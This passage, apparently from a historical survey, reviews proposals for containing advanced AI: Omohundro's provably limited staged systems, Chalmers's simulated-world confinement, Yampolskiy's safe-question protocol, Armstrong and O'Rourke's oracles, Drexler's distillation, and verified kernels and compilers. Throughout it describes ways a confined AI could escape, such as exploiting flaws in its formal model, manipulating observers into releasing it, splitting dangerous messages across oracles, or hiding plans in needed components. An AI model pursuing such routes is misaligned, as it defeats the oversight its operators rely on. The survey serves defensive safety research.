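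S2 can have both fewer constraints and stronger guarantees because constraints determine how much a system may do, while guarantees determine how sure people can be that it does no more than that. The following example of a stage shows how both can change at once. It doesn't come from Omohundro, who never described a particular S1.

Suppose S1 is a theorem prover. People give it a mathematical statement, and it searches for a proof in rounds of at most 1,000 instructions. Before each round it looks for a stop signal from its operators and lowers a counter that started at ten billion. It halts if the signal has come or the counter has reached zero. It therefore runs for at most ten trillion instructions, which take just under an hour on a processor that performs three billion a second. It has 16 gigabytes of memory, and it ends by printing either a proof or the words "none found". The statement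 to prove about it is this:

*For every input, provided that the computer behaves as its formal model describes, S1 halts within ten trillion instructions, and within 1,000 instructions of a stop signal. It writes only to its own 16 gigabytes and its output file, never changes its own code and starts no other program.*

Both time limits follow from the counter and the length of a round. The memory limit follows by induction, because S1 has written nothing outside its own area when it starts, and it checks before every write that the address lies inside that area, so no instruction can be the first to break the rule. Most of the other limits can be checked by searching S1's code for the relevant instructions. The proof holds regardless of how S1 searches or how good it is at finding proofs.

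The next system, S2, is a theorem prover that may use a hundred computers and store useful results from one run to the next. People design a new, simpler processor for it and use S1 to prove that the processor's circuits carry out every instruction correctly. They also use S1 to prove that S2's program, which S1 may have written, stays within S2's wider limits on that processor. They build S2 only if a proof checker accepts both proofs. S2 can do much more than S1, and its guarantee no longer depends on assuming that the processor's design is correct.

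The proof checker removes the need to trust S1's judgement here. Löb's theorem makes it harder to say whether S1 could approve an S2 that will judge its own successors.

### Why limits need both proofs and suitable goals

A designer can prove that a system will stay within certain limits whatever its goals are, but Omohundro considered this dangerous if the goals reward breaking the limits. Such a proof relies on a model of the computer that runs the system, and it holds only as far as the model is accurate. A system that would gain by breaking its limits has a reason to look for errors in the model. Omohundro therefore wanted designers to also choose goals that favour staying within the limits.

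Omohundro did not think goals could replace the proof. It is generally much easier to say what a system should do than to foresee everything it shouldn't. The designers of the chess robot might try to stop it from robbing people at cash machines by making it place a very low value on being within ten feet of one. Money would still help it with chess, so it would rob people from ten feet away. If the designers teach it that stealing is wrong, it may find a way of taking money that doesn't count as stealing.

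A system whose goals favour its limits may also fail to find an action that respects them. And it interprets the limits through its own model of the world, which may differ from the designers' model used in an outside proof. Combining such goals with an outside proof would leave the system no reason to test its limits and give people a reason to believe that the limits hold.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed dozens of such proposals with Yampolskiy in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). They warned that an AI might treat its programmed restrictions as problems to solve on the way to its goals. They also repeated Omohundro's 2008 point that a system can get around a ban by building another system that lacks the ban. Omohundro's 2011 list, but not his 2013 list, included a rule about computations that a program starts, which would cover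 this case.

Requiring suitable goals also adds work to the first stage. In 2011 Omohundro left the choice of preferences to the medium term, but his 2013 argument applies to any limited system clever enough to look for weaknesses, and S1 might be such a system.

### Thompson's compiler and small proof checkers

People usually prove things about a program's source code, but the computer runs a compiler's translation of it. In his Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a tampered compiler that adds a secret entrance when it translates Unix. When it translates the source code of a clean compiler, it adds the tampering to the new compiler too, so the tampering appears in no source code. Somebody could prove that the source code of both Unix and the compiler is correct, and the secret entrance would still be there.

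Omohundro concluded that people need formal methods at every level of a system, and he proposed to start with the proof checker. Checkers are short and easy to write, so people can implement one directly for their own machine and inspect it themselves, without relying on someone else's compiler. They can then use it to check much longer proofs about the compiler, the operating system and finally the AI. Each level relies on the one below it, so only the checker depends on human inspection.

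Omohundro's answer works against Thompson's compiler only if the proofs cover the translated program that the machine runs, and people also have some assurance about the hardware under the checker. It therefore leaves people very little to examine by eye, but it requires many proofs besides the one about the AI.

### Guarantees about physical machines

A proof can establish with certainty what an abstract program does, but Omohundro conceded that people can only put an upper bound on the probability that a physical computer will fail. For example, a cosmic ray may flip a bit in memory, and the computer is then no longer running the program that was proved safe.

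Engineers have long known how to make such failures rarer. The Univac I, an early computer built from unreliable vacuum tubes, did every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. If each unit goes wrong once in a million calculations, and the two fail independently, both will go wrong on the same calculation only once in a trillion. That figure applies to accidental failures, but Omohundro warned that a system working against its limits would try to change the probabilities, which is another reason to choose its goals carefully.

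Omohundro thought the hardware of 2013 was probably good enough for systems that only compute. This was more optimistic than his 2011 slides, where he noted that existing hardware was not designed for accurate formal modelling. He expected systems that act in the physical world to be harder, and in the long run he hoped nanotechnology would help. Drexler had described machines whose designers specify the position of every atom and chemical bond, and Omohundro argued that such machines would be so much like computer programs that people could model them with precise error bounds.

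### Who writes the specification for systems that act in the world?

The limits on S1 cover only what happens inside the computer. For a later system that drives cars or runs a power grid, someone has to state formally what it must not do to people, and the cash machine example shows how such statements fail.

Sotala and Yampolskiy compared this task with cryptography. Researchers have proved many communication protocols secure, but others later broke the implementations. The proofs were correct, but their assumptions did not describe how the protocols worked in practice. Cryptographic security is also simpler to establish than whether a change in an AI's code preserves its goal of respecting human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that proving this might be impossible, but they saw no other way to be highly confident that a system is safe, so they thought researchers should try.

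Omohundro replied that nobody has to write these specifications yet. People can build S1 without settling any ethical question, then take their time over the rest with S1's help. In the 2013 version of the plan, the early systems model human values and forms of government, and people draw on young fields such as positive psychology (the study of what makes people flourish), which he dated to 1998. In the July 2015 post that left the harder properties for later, Omohundro said he was working on specification languages and principles for creating specifications.

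The reply works better for some of S1's tasks than for others. When S1 produces a proof, people can check it without trusting S1. But if S1 produces a formal description of human values, no proof checker can confirm that it is right, because there is no earlier specification to compare it with. The staged plan gives people more time and better tools to judge the description themselves, but they would still need either good reasons to trust S1 or a very good understanding of what it gave them.

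### The missing implementation

Kristen Carlson, a researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School, wrote in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) that Omohundro and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had both proposed formal methods for AI safety, but that neither had shown how to implement them. This is a fair description of Omohundro's slides and posts from 2011 to 2015. He stated the safety properties in English and gave no formal version of any of them and no program with a proof that it satisfies them. Other groups had by then verified real compilers and operating systems, so writing S1's limits in a formal language was perhaps less of an obstacle than building an S1 that could design its own successor.

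Carlson also objected that Omohundro had not considered interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover. Suppose the verifier is colour-blind, and the prover claims that two wallets are red and green. The verifier holds them behind her back, sometimes swaps them, and asks the prover which is which. A prover who can't tell them apart has to guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds. Carlson hoped that people could question a superior AI about its safety in a similar way, and that each generation of AI could question the next.

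Carlson allowed for a small probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whereas Omohundro allowed for the probability of hardware failure. Like an ordinary proof, an interactive proof needs a specification, so users must first identify a property to test and find a way to represent it. Carlson acknowledged that the field lacks a precise definition of "safety".

### What such a limited system could do

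Omohundro admitted that tightly constrained systems, such as one limited to a single computer and a fixed amount of memory, would be less powerful than freer ones and unable to respond creatively to unexpected situations. But he thought they could still be far more powerful than the software of the day. He expected additional computing power to bring large gains at first and smaller ones later, because the first increments capture the broad features of a problem and later ones add refinements. If so, a limited system may lose relatively little, though it would lose more in a complicated environment, where the gains continue for longer.

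Sotala and Yampolskiy saw the scaffolding plan as a possible example of "tool" AI, an idea they took from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that an AI could be safe if it worked like a calculator, computing what people asked for and pursuing no goals of its own. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that systems of this kind could be a useful stepping stone, but not a solution in themselves.

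Carlson accepted that people might build a specialised AI with provable limits, but argued that a general AI is by definition universal, or able to carry out any computation. His objection matters less for S1 than for its successors, because Omohundro did not need S1 to be general. A specialised theorem prover could verify hardware and check the code of S2, and in 2011 he said that one of the first tasks for early safe systems would be to help design a more secure computing infrastructure.

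However, the roadmap also includes tasks that S1 could do only with broad knowledge and much more general abilities. A theorem prover with no knowledge of people cannot design a social contract or model human values, and an immune system for the whole world needs information about what dangerous AI systems look like. A very limited S1 is therefore least suitable for the tasks that make S1 most valuable to the plan.

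### Competition from systems without limits

Omohundro himself gave a strong argument against relying on limited systems. In another post from February 2013, he wrote that harmful systems have no safety limits to observe, so they can be more aggressive and use their resources more efficiently. Safe systems therefore need more resources than harmful ones to keep up. He also thought that once designs for powerful autonomous systems were widely available, people could make them harmful with simple changes to their goals.

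Omohundro also saw economic and military pressure to remove people from decisions. Milliseconds matter in high-frequency trading, and lives can depend on how fast a missile defence system responds. He cited a 2010 report in which the United States Air Force predicted that by 2030 humans would be the weakest link in a wide range of systems.

Sotala and Yampolskiy made the same argument about oracles and programmed restrictions in general. A trading firm that has people approve each decision will lose to one that doesn't, so owners have a reason to loosen the limits on their systems. Someone who is dying, or losing a war, might release a system they know to be dangerous, because a small chance of being saved is better than near-certain death. A proof that a program stays within its limits doesn't prevent its owner from replacing it with another.

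Omohundro proposed stopping harmful systems, preferably before anyone deploys them. He compared them with forest fires, which are fairly easy to put out at the start and extremely difficult to contain once they have grown. This would require pervasive surveillance, but he hoped that intelligent systems could watch only for precisely defined dangerous behaviour and provably keep everything else private. If a harmful system gained resources, the systems enforcing the rules would need some multiple of its resources to defeat it. He did not know the multiple and considered it important to find out. He also expected a middle range in which a defender could survive for a long time against a stronger attacker.

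In his 2014 slides, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro added that mathematics, physics and cryptography limit even a superintelligence. He cited an estimate that the visible universe could have performed at most 10¹²² operations, far too few to try all of the roughly 10¹⁵⁰ possible 500-bit keys. A defender can therefore keep some things secret from any attacker who has to guess the key.

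Omohundro also preferred to avoid the race. When his 2011 interviewer asked how he would use a multibillion-dollar budget to bring about AGI quickly, he said that speed was not the best initial goal and that he would first pay for a clear roadmap to safe systems.

These replies all need a working global immune system, which S1 cannot provide. S1 may run only on specified hardware with specified resources, so it can help design such a system but cannot operate it. That requires a later and much less limited successor. Until people have built and verified that successor, they would have to restrain everyone else's unlimited systems through human laws and agreements.

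## 2012–2015: Limiting what a system is asked, told and allowed to answer

Omohundro's limits suit programs that people can read and reason about. Other researchers assumed that people might not understand an advanced AI at all, and tried to limit the information that passes between it and the outside world. The philosopher David Chalmers called this idea the "leakproof singularity" at a conference in New York in 2009. By "singularity" he meant a process in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones, and so on. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of the talk, reports that Chalmers expected such machines to come from simulated evolution in a virtual world. He also thought this was the safest route, because people could try to stop anything from leaking out.

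### A simulated world with no exit

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treated a proof that an AI and all its descendants will keep benign values as an ideal to aim for. But he thought it optimistic to expect the first AI to come from such a constrained approach, so he also proposed an external safeguard. People would create the first AI systems in a virtual world, where the systems could do as they liked without acting on the physical world. In the ideal case, which he called the leakproof singularity, the laws of the virtual world would ensure that nothing the systems did could let anything out. People would watch the systems in many different environments before deciding whether to release them.

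Chalmers soon conceded that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useless to people unless it affects them, and even observing it lets some information out.

Designers also have to stop information from getting in. A system that has read human texts can work out how its observers think and use that to get them to release it. Chalmers therefore advised against talking to the systems or telling them about people, and wanted as few signs as possible that someone had designed their world. Some signs would remain, because the designers have to choose the world's laws. He thought confining a superintelligence that tried to escape was almost certainly impossible. He recommended the method for the early stages, when the systems are around human level or somewhat above it, because it would probably give people at least some time to observe them. It would also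 almost certainly be safer than giving the first AI systems physical bodies.

One version of the scheme also makes self-improvement harder. The computer runs each AI's mind separately from the physics of the virtual world, so an AI that examines its simulated body finds no brain there and has no easy way to reach its own code. Chalmers expected such systems to become dualists, who believe that mind and matter are separate. An AI might still build a computer inside its world and design another AI on it, but the real computer underneath would limit the new AI's speed and capacity.

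If the observers dislike what they see, they can leave the systems in isolation. Chalmers warned that switching off conscious systems would be a form of genocide, so he suggested slowing the simulation down instead. If the systems seem benign and helpful, people can allow limited communication first, and later give them access to the physical world and their own code. He offered no formal test for whether a system is benign, so people would still have to judge by watching.

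### Questions with two equally likely answers

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, which appeared in print in the same journal in January 2012, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to turn Chalmers's idea into a formal problem and propose a more secure way of handling it. The article addresses what Yampolskiy called the AI confinement problem. Confinement lets authorised information through, unlike a perfect seal. People can therefore still get something useful out of the AI, but somebody has to decide what to authorise.

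Yampolskiy considered open-ended questions too dangerous because the answers give the AI opportunities to manipulate people. He would allow only what he called safe questions, which have two equally likely answers and which people could answer without the AI's help. A group of experts would review each question before anyone asked it. All contact with the AI would go through unintelligent programs that have no option to release it.

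His example is a scientist with two potential cures for cancer. Testing either one takes about three years, and the scientist thinks each is equally likely to succeed. The AI only says which to test first. If exactly one of them works, a scientist who guesses needs three years with good luck and six with bad luck, or four and a half on average. A truthful answer brings this down to three years. Since a coin flip could have given the same answer as the AI, a false answer means six years, which is no worse than an unlucky guess.

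Each answer carries one bit of information, so twenty answers can pick out one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities. Even ten answers can be very valuable if, for example, a scientist has 1,024 potential cures, only one of which works, and can test only one at a time. Testing them in random order would take more than 1,500 years on average, while ten truthful answers would identify the right one. People could find the cure without the AI in principle, but not realistically.

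The comparison with a coin also becomes less reassuring as the number of questions grows. If one particular sequence of twenty answers would lead people to do something disastrous, tossing a coin would produce it only about once in a million attempts, but an AI could choose it every time. The experts would therefore need to consider the combined effect of the answers as well as each question separately.

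A critic of the protocol did not see how anyone could construct a safe question for a non-trivial case. People gain little by asking the AI something they can answer quickly, and when they can't answer a question yet, they often don't know whether they ever could, or how likely each answer is. For example, no expert could certify that people will settle without help the yes-or-no question of whether the halving-and-tripling loop always reaches 1. Yampolskiy's rule works best where people already have a reliable but slow method, as with the two cures, so it leaves out much of what they would most like to ask a superintelligence.

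The same critic doubted that the rule would stop a determined superintelligence from making people want to relax it bit by bit. Each year of work an AI saves strengthens the case for asking it something a little less restricted.

Yampolskiy believed that his communication protocol was verifiably secure against leaks, even if the AI knew exactly how it worked, but he did not expect it to hold an AI forever. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hoped that the protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. Other researchers made a stronger claim in 2016, that containment is incomputable.

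### A list of permitted answers

Yampolskiy's protocol turns an AI into a very restricted oracle. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, examined oracles more generally in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They analysed and criticised various ways of controlling an oracle, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Besides the danger from the oracle's own goals, its owners could use it for selfish or destructive purposes, and some answers might be dangerous in themselves.

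Armstrong later worked out a more precise design with Xavier O'Rourke of the Australian National University. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), they accepted that an oracle has goals and made very pessimistic assumptions about them. Their oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent. It receives the highest possible reward if it escapes, and at least one of the messages it could send would eventually lead to its release. Without further restrictions, it will always send such a message.

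Their low-bandwidth oracle can answer only from a list that people have written in advance. The list may contain just "yes" and "no", or the names of companies on a stock exchange. To allow more general answers, people can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. If they are confident that every message of five bits is safe, the oracle can choose between 32 answers.

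The designers also have to give the oracle a reason to choose well. Suppose the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. People read the answer, act on it if they like, and calculate the reward at the end of the week:

```
reward = (number of companies − rank of the chosen company)
         / (number of companies − 1)
```

With 32 companies, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 30/31 for the second best and 0 for the worst. People must be able to judge the answer afterwards, but unlike under Yampolskiy's rule, they don't need to be able to find it themselves. Judging it can take some ingenuity. For example, if they ask which research project to fund, they can also fund another at random and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

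A share prediction can also be self-fulfilling, because investors may buy whatever the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions for which the best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. With the worst questions, the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, and so largely decides what happens.

An oracle's reward must depend on one answer at a time, because an oracle that cares about its total reward over many questions could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Separate oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, so that an answer takes ten bits, but people trust only five-bit messages. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check the first half and reward the first oracle before they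 consult the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Christiano's genies exploited a similar gap, because his proof checker could confirm a "yes" but nobody could confirm a "no" before asking the next question.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also designed a "counterfactual" oracle, which can give long answers. Usually, the operators shut it down without a reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, compares it with what actually happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best policy is to predict accurately what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

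They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. After training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. The experiment shows how the reward works, although the network was too simple to try to manipulate anyone.

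If its assumptions hold, each design removes the oracle's incentive to send a dangerous message or its ability to do so. Some of these assumptions are hard to check in practice. People have to know that every answer on the list is safe, or that the automatic system can't be manipulated. They also have to build an AI that pursues only the reward for its next answer.

### Drexler's smallest possible learner

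Restricting an AI's answers does not reduce what it knows. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) sought to control the knowledge of the problem-solver itself. Around 1990, he had outlined strategies for managing untrustworthy AI to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky suggested that he write them up, but Drexler, by his own account, procrastinated.

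In the report, Drexler considered a situation in which AI systems could rapidly improve AI systems, nobody understood how they worked inside, and no full solution to their dangers was ready. He assumed that people would use them anyway because the profits and the benefits to science and health would be so large. He therefore looked for relatively safe uses that could give researchers more time and perhaps help them find a lasting solution.

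"MDL" stands for minimum description length. A system's description length is the amount of information needed to specify it, and Drexler wanted the shortest system that could still learn extremely well. An AI that can improve other AI systems normally aims to make them more capable. He proposed to give it a different target:

```
Improve(initial AI, initial AI, shortest system that passes the tests)
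    → distilled AI
```

The first "initial AI" does the rewriting and the second is the system it rewrites. Developers test each candidate only after it has studied suitable lessons, so it doesn't have to contain anything that the lessons can teach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initial AI takes up 10 gigabytes, of which 9.9 hold vocabulary, history and biology and 0.1 holds its ability to learn. A version that discards the 9.9 gigabytes and picks up what it needs from the lessons can pass the same tests at a hundredth of the size. (Machine-learning researchers also use "distillation" for training a small network to imitate a larger one, which transfers knowledge. Drexler's method is meant to strip it out.)

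Drexler compared a distilled learner to an infant, who is born with a strong ability to learn language but no vocabulary. The learner would probably keep some mathematics and logic, at least implicitly, but it could not derive the words of English or the events of human history from them. Detailed plans for acting in the world should also disappear, because they have to contain information about particular things in the world, which takes up space and doesn't help with the tests.

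An AI trying to preserve a plan might hide it in parts that the learner needs. Drexler replied that the distillation process could build new, more compact parts that do the same job. "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded", he wrote. But the initial AI does this rebuilding, so the reply works only if that AI isn't already trying to deceive people. Drexler assumed that the ability to improve AI systems would arrive before dangerous goals and plans. If it didn't, he thought developers could return to a version saved before the trouble began and develop it along a different path.

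### From an empty learner to a team of specialists

The distilled system is powerful but has almost no knowledge, so developers make several copies and teach each one a different specialty. They select and record everything each copy learns, a practice Drexler called knowledge metering. One copy might learn to prove theorems, and another to solve the structural and thermal problems of a hypersonic aircraft. A second round of distillation can then remove whatever a specialist doesn't need, including its ability to learn. If developers also restart it from the same saved state before every task, it can't accumulate information between tasks.

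Narrow specialist programs solve only parts of most practical problems, so Drexler proposed combining them. In his engineering example, a user describes a design in words and sketches to a program that can process the user's language and the relevant engineering concepts. Another program turns this into a formal physical description. Other specialists propose designs and test them in simulation, and another program explains the results to the user. The specialists that do the engineering receive only physical descriptions and need no information about the user. A curator program stores good designs in a catalogue, so the system can build on earlier work without its specialists retaining any memory of earlier tasks.

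| Technique | What it limits | What Drexler did not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | What the learner knows at the start | That the learner keeps nothing dangerous |
| Knowledge metering | What it learns from its lessons | How much more it can infer from them |
| Restarting from a saved state | What it keeps between tasks | How much a single task can reveal |
| Combining specialists | What each specialist has to know | That the whole system has no dangerous abilities |

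The most obvious weakness of knowledge metering is that a system may infer what it hasn't been told. A system that designs aircraft, for example, needs to know how air pressure changes with height, and from a full set of those figures it could work out much about the planet's gravity and atmosphere. Drexler thought the limits of inference would sometimes be clear, but could be extraordinarily hard to judge for informal knowledge about the world. Chalmers faced the same difficulty in judging what an AI might infer from the design of its virtual world.

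Drexler wrote that his techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, since safe specialists could combine into a system with unexpected and practically unlimited abilities. He also pointed out that designing a circuit and planning a strategy both involve finding means to an end, with no sharp boundary between them. He left open, among other questions, where dangerous agency begins and which of his safeguards would fail for the same reason.

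### Why the method suited learned systems

Drexler's method relies on steps that developers can take even if they can't interpret any of the numbers inside a system. They can measure its size, record what they teach it and restart it from a saved copy. The method doesn't require a program whose behaviour people can prove things about, as Omohundro's did, or a formal statement of what counts as a good answer, as Christiano's did.

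Drexler noted that a deep learning system may have a surprisingly short specification, yet training on gigabytes of data can turn it into megabytes of numbers that nobody understands. The untrained network is something like his empty learner, and developers already choose its training data and routinely save copies they can return to. He hoped that safety advice based on such familiar habits would appeal to researchers with little interest in abstract arguments about superintelligence.

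The method offers weaker evidence than a proof. Anyone can count the bits in a distilled learner and rerun the tests, so it is easy to check that a system belongs to the class of small programs that pass them. But these checks establish only an upper limit on how much information the system contains. They don't show what that information is or that the system will behave safely, and even a small program can do harm. Drexler claimed only that people could assume "with high confidence" that a properly distilled learner lacked significant knowledge of subjects unrelated to its tests.

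Even this confidence depends on developers being willing to teach a system only what its task requires. An AI that designs aircraft can do its job without knowing any politics, but one that has to discuss any subject with anyone needs to learn a great deal about people, so limiting its knowledge would exclude very little.

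## 2009–2015: What had been proved about real software and agents

Omohundro's plan relied on formal methods that could handle real software. By 2009, one project had verified an operating system kernel and another had verified a compiler, which gave a fair idea of what such methods could do. Omohundro wanted proofs about both kinds of software before anyone ran an AI on top of them.

### The seL4 kernel

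The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program on the computer. A team at the Australian research centre NICTA built seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel that does only the jobs that need this access. It shares out processor time and memory and passes messages between programs, while file systems, networking and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, compared with millions of lines of code in Linux.

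In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification states what the kernel may do. For example, it allows the scheduler to run any program that is ready. A more detailed design narrows the choice to the ready program with the highest priority, and programs of equal priority take turns. The C code implements this design with arrays and pointers. The team proved that every step of the C code matches a step the design allows, and that every step of the design matches one the abstract specification allows, so the code never does anything the abstract specification rules out.

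Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. One invariant is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The team had to show that each operation preserves all the invariants. This is the same kind of induction as in the multiplication example, but far longer.

If its assumptions hold, the proof guarantees that seL4 never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, even if the programs running on it are malicious. A verified kernel could therefore help to keep an AI within fixed limits without anyone verifying the AI. The kernel must also control which program can reach which memory, and in 2009 the team had proved this only for a simplified model. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) extended that proof to the kernel itself.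 It also proved that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code specifies, so a tampered compiler like Thompson's could not have inserted anything into it unnoticed.

The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the assembly code, the management of the processor's caches and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Klein and colleagues also accepted that the kernel would share any mistakes in its specification. But the specification is about a third the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and it uses simpler concepts, so it is easier to inspect.

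The programmers restricted how they wrote the code to make the proof manageable. They wrote the detailed design in a restricted part of the programming language Haskell and proved that every function in it terminates. In the C code, they avoided several common features, such as jumps to arbitrary places in the program. The verified kernel also runs on only one processor, because programs that run at the same time and share data are much harder to reason about.

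Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects using the kernel and work on an x86 version had exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144. Many were typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

### The CompCert compiler

CompCert translates most of the C language into instructions for the PowerPC processor, which was popular in aircraft. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Xavier Leroy proved that the translated program behaves as the source program specifies, unless the source program does something undefined, such as reading outside an array. CompCert may also report an error and produce no translation. A compiler that always did this would count as verified too, so users have to test whether CompCert is useful.

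Leroy wrote the verified parts of CompCert in the programming language of the proof system Coq, a total language of the sort Turner recommended. He had to rewrite textbook algorithms to suit it, but CompCert took at most about twice as long as a standard compiler to compile a program. CompCert is good evidence that people can write serious software in a total language.

Leroy handled one step of compilation much as Christiano wanted to handle answers from an untrusted AI. A processor has only a few registers, and the compiler must not put two variables in the same register if the program still needs both. Finding a good arrangement is difficult, so Leroy left the search to unverified code and proved the correctness of a small checker instead. If the checker rejects the arrangement, CompCert stops. Every valid arrangement produces a correct program, so it doesn't matter which one the unverified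 code picks. The choice did matter with Christiano's genies, which were dangerous because a valid proof could also carry a message.

Users of CompCert still have to trust Leroy's formal definitions of C and of PowerPC instructions, some unverified parts of CompCert such as the parser, and the ordinary compiler that compiled it.

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified program | 7,500 lines of C | about 5,900 lines of Coq |
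| Proof | 200,000 lines, including tools and libraries | about 32,000 lines |
| Lines of proof per line of program | about 27 | about 5 |
| Work | 20 person-years on the proof, of which 9 went into tools and libraries | about 3 person-years, including writing the compiler |

### What the ratios implied for a large AI program

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts only 7,500 lines of the kernel's code as verified because the proof omits the start-up code. At the same ratio of proof to code, an AI program with a million lines of code would need about 27 million lines of proof. The part of the proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, or one for every 680 lines of code, so a million lines would take nearly 1,500 person-years. The team expected a second kernel to need only six person-years, and at that rate a million lines would take 800. At CompCert's rate they would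 take about 500, though a line of Coq usually does more than a line of C. All these figures date from before 2023, when AI systems that write proofs began to reduce the work required.

A large company could have afforded 1,500 person-years, but the estimate assumes that the work grows in proportion to the program. If twice as many operations each have to preserve twice as many invariants, there are four times as many combinations to prove.

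Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, gave reasons for more optimism in a 2014 interview with MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A kernel's parts depend closely on each other, but designers can divide a larger system into components that a verified kernel keeps apart. They can then verify each component separately, and some may need no verification. For example, to stop programs from altering a log file, designers can put a small filter in front of the file system that blocks every attempt. Only the filter and the connections between components then need a proof. Earlier proofs can also reduce the work needed for later ones. The team later proved that seL4 prevents unauthorised changes to data, which took a twentieth of the effort of the original code proof because they worked from the abstract specification.

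Slides from NICTA (2009) still listed million-line systems as future work. In 2014, Klein said that things would become much more interesting if researchers could verify systems ten times larger.

### Verified agents and what they try to do

A large AI program also needs a specification, and people know much better what a kernel should do than what an intelligent machine should. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, reduced this problem by verifying only the part of a machine that makes the important decisions. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, an autopilot flies the aircraft, while a separate program chooses the destination and takes over when something unexpected happens. They called this program a rational agent, meaning one that has explicit reasons for its choices.

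The programmer gives the agent some initial beliefs, which may be false, and a set of plans. Each plan states what to do about a goal when the agent has certain beliefs. One example from *Verifying autonomous systems* looks like this in simplified notation:

```
goal:     eat
beliefs:  has money; has no food
plan:     adopt the goal of getting to the shop
          buy food
          adopt the goal of getting home
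          eat
          add the belief "has eaten"
```

Other parts of the system carry out actions such as buying food. They also turn sensor readings into simple facts, such as whether a measurement has passed a threshold. The agent therefore handles far fewer situations than the whole machine does.

A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of another program and tests whether a property holds in each. Fisher, Dennis and Webster adapted a model checker for Java programs so that it could check agents. Whenever an agent might receive information from outside, the checker follows each possibility in turn.

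They applied it to a robot that looks for survivors after an earthquake, and verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave the area, it also believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. Suppose the area has three rooms and the robot stops at the first survivor it detects. There are four possible runs, because it may detect someone in the first, second or third room, or in none of them. If the programmer had mistakenly allowed the robot to leave after two rooms, the property would fail in any run where both were empty, and the checker would return such a run as a counterexample. The number of runs grows quickly with more information. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts arriving together have more than a million combinations.

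The method found real errors. A simulated satellite was supposed to return to its path after a broken fuel line knocked it off course. The checker could not confirm that it always would, and the researchers discovered that a badly timed order to go elsewhere could make it try to move to two places at once. They also translated three rules for pilots into logic. One requires an aircraft to turn right when another approaches head-on. For this rule, they verified that whenever the agent believes something is approaching, it believes it is heading right.

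All these properties concern the agent's beliefs, goals and actions. The proof would still be correct if the rescue robot left a survivor behind because its sensors missed someone under the rubble. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argued that nobody can prove what will happen in the world, because no model of the world is exact. They could prove that the agent always tries to achieve its goals and never chooses something it believes is dangerous. They thought this was a fair standard, since people call drivers safe if they consider all the available information and make the safest choice. Authorities that certify aircraft usually assume that a human pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas an agent's choices can be examined.

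Engineers can combine the proof with any good evidence they have about the other parts of the machine. For instance, if they know separately that the satellite's navigation always reaches its target path, a proof that the agent starts the navigation also establishes that the satellite gets there.

An agent could meet this standard and still do great harm if its beliefs leave out something important. For example, an agent with no beliefs about people cannot knowingly endanger them, even when its actions harm them.

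The researchers had not yet considered learning or planning in any detail. In MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher explained that separate modules did the planning and the agent only chose between the plans they produced. He wanted to keep the agent as small as possible because verifying a very large one would probably be infeasible. The proofs therefore covered a small set of readable rules and left out much of what people would call the machine's intelligence.

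### How much confidence a proof gives

In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, used examples from cryptography to warn against reading too much into the word "provable". In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a very large number. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and the cryptographer Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message. In 2007, researchers published a protocol with a four-page security proof, but the proof contained an error, and others easily broke the protocol two years later.

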